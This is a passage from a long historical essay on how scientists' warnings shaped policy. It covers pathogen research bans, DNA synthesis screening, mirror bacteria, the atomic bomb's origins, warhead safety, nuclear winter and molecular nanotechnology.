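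In November the NSABB recommended removing the methods from both papers, the first time it had asked for any restriction on publication. The Dutch government, which had more authority, required Fouchier to apply for an export licence under a European law against weapons proliferation, then granted it within days. In January 2012 leading influenza laboratories agreed to a moratorium. A World Health Organization panel recommended full publication in February, and the NSABB reversed its position in March. Critics thought the board had given in to pressure from scientists, although by then it had also seen revised versions of the papers.

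The NIH released a four-page policy on dual-use research at the same time, six months after Fouchier's announcement. The basic idea was eight years old and experts had already prepared the content, but it took a public dispute about a particular virus to get the policy adopted.

### From a pause to a ban

Laboratory accidents led to the next change. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. These incidents weakened the claim that the best laboratories do not make such mistakes, although none involved an engineered virus and nobody fell ill. In October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, known as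 gain-of-function research.

The government also commissioned a formal study of the risks and benefits, but it did not settle the argument. Rozell thinks this was predictable, because there is no accepted way to put a value on research, and estimating risks requires value judgements that people often make without noticing. He would use such studies to help scientists design safer experiments, not to decide which experiments to allow.

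In 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review for work that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects went through it. A broader policy followed in 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy.

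COVID-19 was an unusual focusing event because it changed both the politics of laboratory research and policy on it, although nobody had established that such research caused the pandemic. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out in July and replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bars federal funding for research that seeks or is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that might produce one of these outcomes can go ahead only after a new independent body has reviewed it. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk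 Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work.

The seven outcomes match those in the 2012 policy almost word for word, and most of them go back to the Fink report. This is good evidence that the experts shaped the content of the ban. But Fink's committee wanted reviewers to weigh such experiments case by case, while the new policy uses much of the committee's list to decide what the government will not fund at all.

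Even people who wanted stricter rules are unsure what the ban covers. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, as saying that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon she thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a microbiologists' society would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and training.

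The text gives them some grounds for complaint. It prohibits the research but adds in a footnote that officials should weigh possible medical benefits. It also sets two different deadlines for agency guidance, November 2026 and January 2027. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review body are in place. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspensions cover 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

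Like the 1976 gene-splicing guidelines, the policy depends on the government's power as a funder. The U.S. Government acknowledges in the policy that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. The 1976 guidelines may soon be replaced, since NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards and relax the rules for low-risk research.

### Twenty years of advice on DNA orders

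Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In the early 2000s, some of these companies voluntarily began screening orders, which means comparing each one with known sequences from dangerous microbes and checking that the customer is legitimate. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that all of them should screen their orders.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the policies that followed, beginning in 2004, when Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the harmless relative used as a vaccine. Companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious crime, and the NSABB later recommended repealing the law.

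In June 2006 a reporter from The Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London. Scientists had helped him choose a piece that posed as little danger as possible. That December the NSABB recommended mandatory screening standards and asked the government to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that met them.

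Officials instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010. They argued, reasonably, that guidance is easier to update than a law and does not need a regulator. By 2015 most companies were following it. That year the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, pointed out that many customers had federal grants, enough that a funding condition would give companies a strong incentive to comply. The government introduced no such condition until 2024, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for one.

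Worry about AI explains only part of this change. The White House began to review the guidance in 2018, after Canadian scientists showed that they could make horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA. Health officials published a much stricter draft in April 2022, eighteen months before the AI order. The specialists therefore already had a proposal ready when worry about AI gave the White House a reason to tie funding to it.

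Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, explain the change as one of Kingdon's policy windows. They count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022. Their total includes letters, reports and bills that never passed, so it is a better measure of attention than of policy. They also infer that the window exists from the same activity it is meant to explain. Their evidence about industry is more useful, because companies' support for binding rules is unusual and independent of what the government did.

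Those companies have a commercial motive, as DuPont did with CFCs. Experts who check suspicious orders are expensive, while the price of DNA keeps falling, so a firm that skips the checks can undercut its rivals. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated method, but withdrew it within months after critics called it less effective than the checks many firms already ran.

The 2024 condition barely took effect. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The condition was due to start on 26 April, and nine days later Trump directed officials to revise or replace it in Executive Order 14292, on dangerous pathogen research. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late and almost twenty years after the NSABB's advice. The final version therefore came from an order about laboratory safety, although AI was still part of the argument.

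In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined biologists and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. Their letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), notes that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields. But it calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and bases its case on the older concerns. Within three weeks, Senator Ossoff quoted the letter to the White House science office (Ossoff, 2026).

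The November policy is much stronger than the voluntary guidance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, whose screening tools the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must run only jobs that an approved tool has authorised. The policy will be fully in force in October 2027.

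It still doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories. Two bipartisan bills that would close that gap were pending in November. Britain has only voluntary guidance, while the European Union is considering a requirement for all suppliers, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue.

Experts quoted in another Chinese report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), mostly welcomed the American policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Gronvall noted that the rules leave out the many DNA-making machines already in use. She also returned to the 2005 argument that governments should spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in an epidemic of any origin.

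### Bacteria that nobody has made

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists have made some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

Biologists were enthusiastic about mirror organisms at first. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Church and the writer Ed Regis promoted the idea in their book *Regenesis*. They thought mirror organisms would be safe because they could not interact with other life, and useful to industry because viruses could not infect them.

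In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Church, warned in the journal *Science* that this isolation could make mirror bacteria extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, which would also have no natural predators. With enough nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, it could spread through people, animals and plants. *Microbial Primer*, a later review, concludes that neither secure laboratories nor new treatments could make the risk acceptable.

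Some of the 38, including the lead author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells. Their warning was more credible because they were arguing against their own research. At Asilomar in 1975, by contrast, most participants wanted to resume their experiments. The 2024 group wanted nobody to create mirror life unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They thought mirror life might become possible in 10 to 30 years, and set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on a Japanese symposium.

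Official bodies responded quickly. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* lists a briefing for the United States Congress and an expert meeting under Britain's chief scientific adviser, both in January 2025. An ethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations science and culture agency, discussed the danger in a report that year. In September, Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the scientists' recommendations. Paris and Manchester also hosted international meetings. Most of these actions drew official attention to mirror life but created no binding obligations.

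The United States went further in July 2026, when its new policy on high-risk research included creating mirror organisms in the funding ban. The policy mentions them only in two short footnotes, but these are strong evidence of the 2024 paper's influence. The paper had made mirror organisms a policy concern only nineteen months earlier, and without it officials would have had little reason to mention them. The scientists were also lucky in their timing, since the government was already writing a ban and could add mirror organisms to it. No company sold mirror bacteria, so few people had a stake in opposing the addition.

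Some scientists think the discussion has been one-sided. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that the possible benefits deserve attention as well as the risks. The 2024 group did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs, so a ban on whole organisms need not harm medicine much.

A harder problem came up at the British meeting. According to its notes, many of the risks will remain unclear unless someone makes mirror life. Gene splicing had posed the same difficulty, but the NIH could start with strict rules and relax them later. The 2024 group thinks a first mirror bacterium might be too dangerous to study even in a secure laboratory. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet passed a law against making one, and the American ban does not apply to laboratories that take no federal money.

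## When did a warning help to create the danger it described?

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted nobody to make them. But the physicists who warned the American and British governments about atomic bombs in 1939 and 1940 feared that Germany would build one, so they advised their own governments to start work first. Germany never came close to making a bomb, but the United States did make them and dropped two on Japan in August 1945.

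### A patent on an undiscovered reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, moved from Germany to London in 1933 to escape the Nazis. That September he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons can enter an atom's nucleus easily because they have no electric charge. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, every reaction could start two more, and a large enough lump of the element would release enormous energy. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934.

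Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, until the end of 1938, and the reactions he had in mind could not have made a bomb. The British War Office refused to keep his patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in February 1936, after he warned it of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", according to AI Impacts.

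Historians disagree about what the patent was for. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, writes that Szilard wanted to keep the idea from Hitler's scientists. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks Szilard mainly wanted official interest and research money, which a secret weapons patent could attract because military experts would have to examine it. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and defends the officials who ignored him, since his scheme depended on a reaction nobody had seen. Still, the patent left Szilard unusually well prepared when news of fission arrived.

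### The secrecy campaign

In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists share their dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", a problem close to what Collingridge later called the control dilemma.

Leo Szilard tried again in New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It) tells the popular version, in which Fermi explained that he thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10%, and the physicist Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. In Szilard's own account, given in *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility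 of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. In March 1939 the Columbia physicists estimated about two, barely enough. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia that week. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication because most of his colleagues wanted to, and leading physicists in Britain promised to cooperate.

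Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away. They also wanted credit for their discoveries, which would help them raise money for nuclear power. A mistaken news report suggested that Americans had already announced the main result. As far as the group knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had written to them.

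In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Their paper contained no warning, but physicists could see what it implied. George Thomson decided to alert the British government, several German scientists wrote to their ministries, and the German war office started a secret nuclear project.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi's superior to ask Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The finding meant that ordinary graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption and relied on heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Soviet scientists published an accurate result for graphite in a leading American journal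 in 1940, and that the Germans seem not to have noticed.

By the summer of 1940 a committee of American physicists was screening every paper on fission. The secrecy itself alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that well-known names had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

### A letter and a calculation

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. It warned that Germany might make atomic bombs and suggested that the United States look into them too. Roosevelt responded that October by setting up a small Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. The government spent about $15 million on the subject in the next three years, and more than a hundred times as much in the three after that.

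Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, repeats the usual view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bombs. Wellerstein disagrees, and the spending figures support him. The committee was only meant to find out whether reactors or bombs were feasible, and by 1941 the Americans had decided that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. He thinks some other part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee anyway.

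Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote the document that changed officials' minds. They calculated the critical mass, the smallest lump of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons cause fission throughout a lump but escape only through its surface, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. The French physicist Francis Perrin had estimated the critical mass of uranium at 44 tons. In February 1940 Frisch asked what would happen with pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) describes the two men staring at each other when they calculated its critical mass as about 600 grams.

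They then estimated the energy (E) that a sphere of uranium-235 would release before it blew itself apart and stopped the reaction:

E ≈ 0.2 × M × (R/τ)² × (√(R/R_c) − 1)

M is the mass of the sphere, R its radius, R_c the radius of a sphere of exactly the critical mass, and τ the time the number of neutrons takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. When R equals R_c, the last bracket is zero and there is no explosion, so a bomb needs more than the critical mass. For a sphere of about five kilograms, the formula gave an energy equivalent to 10,000 tons of TNT. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) notes that many later copies of the memorandum misprint the energy as a hundred times larger.

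Frisch and Peierls sent their memorandum to the government in March 1940. They warned that no shelter would protect people from an atomic bomb, and that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Officials set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, chaired by Thomson. When its members checked the numbers, James Chadwick saw that Frisch and Peierls had assumed uranium-235 splits far more readily than American measurements suggested, and he began new experiments with Frisch at Liverpool. The correct critical mass for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is 46 kilograms, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). In mid-1941 the committee reported that a bomb would need about 11 kilograms and urged the government to pursue one, preferably with the Americans (*The atomic bomb*, 2026).

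The memorandum was much more specific than Einstein's letter. It named a material, estimated the amount needed and predicted the resulting explosion, all of which a committee could test. The estimated amount was about 75 times too small, which made the project look easier than it was. Britain, unlike the United States, was at war in March 1940, so British officials had more reason to listen to any such proposal.

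Even a detailed calculation had to reach someone who would act on it. When the MAUD report reached Washington in July 1941, Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He persuaded several influential Americans, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took control of the work away from Briggs's committee. Wellerstein considers this the real turning point. In Germany, an anonymous report to the army in spring 1942 put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) notes that this range includes the correct figure. Germany still did not start a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

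The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard's efforts as a whole and summarised her conclusions in *New report*. Szilard correctly predicted the chain reaction, the power of the bomb and its possible importance in a war with Germany. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project, though this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter alerted Roosevelt but doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American project. Szilard was much better at forecasting than at getting governments to do what he wanted. His most lasting effect may have been on secrecy, since the physicists' voluntary censorship gradually became the wartime system.

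### Was there a race with Germany?

Haydn Belfield, co-author of *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, argues that the scientists thought they were in a race with Germany when they were not. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme, partly because it expected the work to take too long to affect the war. The Manhattan Project therefore had no German bomb to deter. In Belfield's view, it mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, because the United States would hardly have spent 0.4% of its national income on them in peacetime.

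The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany began a secret project before Britain or the United States did. Its physicists understood by July 1940 that plutonium, an element made in reactors, could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 their experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Germany could also have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. Einstein later said he "would have done nothing" had he known Germany would fail.

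How long the belief lasted is harder to defend. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Military History Now, 2018) claims that by the summer of 1942 British intelligence knew that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two addresses in Germany, at least one of them a research institute. That is thin evidence about a whole country's plans. *New Insights?*, a study of Bohr's letters, quotes a statement that intelligence reports had made the German position "quite clear" by the autumn of 1943. Houghton, in a dissertation on atomic intelligence, dates the American discovery to 1944. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says that in November of that year Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the American mission to investigate the German programme, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Preston (2017) says the Allies became certain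 only shortly before Germany surrendered.

These dates partly reflect different standards of proof. The Allies probably had good reason to doubt the German threat by the end of 1943, and very little reason to believe in it a year later. Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and the United States spied so little on the programme they feared most. Better information in 1943 would have been especially valuable, because about half of the money for the American bomb was spent in 1944.

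It might not have stopped the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, left at the end of 1944 when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. No other scientist resigned for that reason. He later said in IEER's *Always the Target* that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb. The project's purpose had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. Belfield's argument is therefore much stronger against continuing the project than against starting it.

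The United States made a similar mistake in 1957, when a panel advising President Eisenhower warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. The government quickly built up its own missiles. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles in place. The United States had about forty at the time.

### What a warning gives away

Ord argues that one of the most important secrets about the bomb was that it could work. Governments hesitated because they might spend vast sums and get nothing. Evidence of a rival's progress reduced their doubt, and a successful test or attack removed it. In September 1941 a Soviet spy in a British minister's office sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists first heard of its findings. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme during the war and again immediately after Hiroshima.

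Anyone who reads a warning about a weapon also learns that the weapon is possible and useful. Frisch and Peierls could hardly have avoided this, because the calculation that made their warning credible was the same one a government needed to start planning. By contrast, officials who believed the chemists' 1974 warning about CFCs had no reason to produce more CFCs, because knowing that a refrigerant destroys ozone gives no country an advantage over its rivals.

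### The Franck report

By 1944 some of the scientists were more worried about what would follow the war. Bohr persuaded Roosevelt that telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it might prevent an arms race, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea.

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a more formal attempt. James Franck, a refugee from Germany, chaired the group, and Szilard was a member. They argued in a report that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington and left it at the office of the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. In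 a covering note, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, objected that the report ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save.

Compton also sat on a panel with Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. Officials had asked the four scientists to look for a harmless demonstration of the bomb that would make Japan surrender, and they reluctantly reported that they could not find one. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a proper chance to surrender before using the bomb, but it never reached him.

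The timing was bad because the first bomb was weeks from completion. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. The scientists also had little access to the people making the decision. Roosevelt had decided in 1941 to keep them out of policy, and secrecy rules stopped them from appealing to the public.

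The scientists also disagreed among themselves. In January 1944 Szilard told Bush that political control of uranium would hardly be possible unless bombs "have actually been used in this war". Edward Teller made a similar argument in July 1945. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have prevented an arms race, but the Franck group was right that the American lead would be short. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts had thought likely.

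### Safer warheads, twenty years late

A later warning offered the military no new weapon. It came from engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and mechanical parts of American nuclear weapons. Before 1968, designers had not fully allowed for fires and plane crashes. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, a single switch prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding at full power. In January 1968 another bomber crashed in Greenland, and the ordinary explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

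That year Sandia set up a department to study what accidents do to a weapon. Its engineers burned and crushed components, and found that fire could turn an insulating circuit board into a conductor and send current where it should not go. By 1972 they had a solution in which the firing circuit would sit behind barriers that opened only to a signal unlike anything an accident could produce, and an essential part would fail in a fire before the barriers did. They also recommended explosives that were much harder to set off by accident.

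New bombs had the safer circuits from 1976, but thousands of older weapons did not. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, pressed for the government to modify or retire them, and in 1974 his superior put the request in writing. Some Sandia managers thought repairing old weapons would mean admitting a mistake. Others preferred to spend the money on research and wait for new designs to replace the old ones. The armed forces already had the weapons and disliked changes that might make the weapons slower to use. Between 1975 and 1990 the engineers showed their burned circuit boards to more than 5,000 outside officials and officers, who mostly listened politely.

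The delay ended when the engineers reached people with more power and less to lose. Peurifoy helped to recruit Gordon Moe, a former White House official, to lead a federal safety review in 1988. The following year he met Senator John Glenn for half an hour, and Glenn took the matter to the secretary of energy. The Washington Post published the story in spring 1990, and in June Defence Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A, the most worrying missile, off alert. The Cold War was ending by then, so the military had less need to keep the missile ready. For sixteen years, the engineers had been able to show officials physical evidence of the danger and a tested remedy.

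## What became of warnings about nuclear winter, nanotechnology and asteroids?

Warnings about nuclear winter, nanotechnology and asteroids all date from the 1980s, but only the astronomers who warned about asteroids got roughly what they asked for. Early in the decade, a group of scientists studied how thousands of nuclear explosions would affect the climate and concluded that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests even in countries far from the war. Eric Drexler, an engineer, wrote that machines built from single molecules might copy themselves out of control. Astronomers urged governments to look for asteroids that could hit the Earth.

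### The 1983 calculation

Research on asteroids helped start research on nuclear winter. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an asteroid had raised a worldwide cloud of dust that killed off the dinosaurs. Some of the scientists who modelled that cloud went on to study the dust from nuclear explosions. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from the fires started by those explosions might matter more than the dust, because soot absorbs sunlight strongly.

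Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated the combined effect. Their main scenario was a war with a total explosive power of 5,000 megatons, or 5 billion tons of TNT. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. Soot high in the column absorbed sunlight, warming the air there and leaving the ground dark and cold. In wars of this size, daylight could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Most surprisingly, even 100 megatons could have a large effect if the bombs burned enough city centres.

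The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or coastlines. The team acknowledged that the oceans, which cool slowly, would make the winter milder than the model predicted.

Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series, described the results on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers. A public conference in Washington followed the next day, but the journal *Science* did not publish the paper until 23 December. Critics complained that the team had gone public before other scientists could check the work. About 100 scientists had discussed a draft at a closed meeting in April, so the complaint is only partly fair, but anyone else who doubted the claim had no technical paper to examine for almost eight weeks.

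Sagan also argued that a country that launched a successful first strike might be ruined by the smoke, even if its enemy barely fired back. Edward Teller, the weapons physicist, called him a "propagandizer". As Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Teller did not deny that the smoke might cool the Earth, but said the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know whether it would.

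Later models that included winds and oceans predicted less extreme cooling. In 1986 the climatologist Stephen Schneider and his colleague Starley Thompson wrote that the effects would be more like autumn than winter. Even a few degrees of cooling in the growing season can destroy a rice or wheat crop, so the milder forecasts still implied widespread famine.

### Two leaders and the war plans

The warning about nuclear winter reached both Reagan and Gorbachev. In February 1985 Reagan mentioned nuclear winter by name to the *New York Times*, saying that a volcano had once brought snow in July and asking what a whole nuclear exchange would do. Gorbachev said in an interview in 2000 that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act.

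Neither remark shows that the research changed a decision. Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev spoke more than a decade later and had strong economic reasons to cut military spending. Their 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles but left most warheads in place. The research may have given both men another reason to do what they already wanted, which is a conceptual use at most.

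In March 1985 the Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter was possible but very uncertain, and that it strengthened the case for existing policy, including Reagan's planned missile defences. A government that accepted the warning could respond by reducing its arsenal, aiming at fewer cities, or trying to shoot down incoming missiles.

War plans are secret, but there is no public sign that planners changed them to limit the smoke. One reason, offered by the sociologist Lynn Eden in her 2004 book *Whole World on Fire*, is that for decades American planners estimated the damage from blast but left out the damage from fire, which they considered too unpredictable. Without estimates of fires, they could not calculate smoke. According to Ross, the department's assessments have still covered only "prompt military effects", such as blast and local fallout. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*,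 a summary of a 2024 report from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a collapse of official interest since the 1980s.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Research revived in 2007, when some of the original scientists began to model smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. They found that these could also cool the planet enough to harm agriculture. The result depends on how much soot gets above the weather, which is roughly a product of five quantities:

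soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per ton of fuel burned × share of soot that rises high enough

If each of the five could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction.

Most scientists agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth for years, because no rain falls at that height to wash it out. They disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much soot there. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated a city fire and found that most of the soot stayed below the stratosphere. Critics replied that the team had modelled an American suburb, which contains much less to burn than a dense Asian city.

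Evidence from real fires is mixed. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disrupt harvests across South Asia, but the smoke stayed low and had only regional effects. His mistake damaged the reputation of the nuclear winter theory, although scattered oil wells are a poor model for a burning city. Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia around the start of 2020 did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and made it rise further.

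Ross notes that scientists in universities and civilian agencies have generally supported the nuclear winter theory, while those in the laboratories that design nuclear weapons have generally disputed it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear force helps to explain this. That may be true, but where scientists work doesn't settle how high the soot would rise. Many of the university scientists also started this work because the arms race alarmed them, and Ross accepts that neither side was politically neutral.

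In 2021 Congress ordered a new review. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) covered the sequence from explosions to food supplies and found large uncertainties at every step. Its committee did no modelling itself but proposed four scenarios for others to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have, and some had assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee recommended that government agencies support coordinated comparisons of the competing models, and it gave several of the tasks to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories.

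The United Nations is conducting another review of the effects of nuclear war. Its last comparable study dates from 1988. The General Assembly voted for the new review in December 2024, although three nuclear-armed countries, Britain, France and Russia, voted against it. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* gives the deadline as 2027. In June 2026, speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* said that the worst cases could still cause greater cooling than the last ice age.

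Masao Tomonaga, the panel's deputy chair and a survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, has already told reporters that he hopes to influence nuclear states by showing "through the power of science" that nuclear war would annihilate humanity, according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. Few climate models support a claim that strong, and governments that opposed the panel could cite his remark to dismiss its report.

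### Machines that copy themselves

Drexler's warning was much more speculative, because the dangerous machine did not exist and many chemists thought it never could. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", molecular devices that could build objects, including copies of themselves, by positioning reactive molecules precisely. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one assembler would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. Given enough raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

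Drexler wanted the research to continue. He thought other countries would develop the technology anyway, and wrote in 2003 that failing to develop it would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". The physicists of 1939 had reasoned in much the same way, and Drexler compared his studies to the early calculations about nuclear chain reactions. But Frisch and Peierls could name a material and estimate how much of it a bomb needed, whereas Drexler could describe what an assembler would do but not how to make the first one.

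Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said assemblers were impossible. Baum (2003) introduces his exchange of letters with Drexler in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley argued that controlling a reaction would mean controlling every atom near it, and that the "fingers" needed to hold those atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules in cells, do precise chemistry without them.

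Smalley replied that enzymes, Drexler's own example, work in water, and that nothing that works in water can build steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would instead use computer-controlled conveyors and mechanical arms to control where the molecules met. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler had never shown that more than a few reactions would work.

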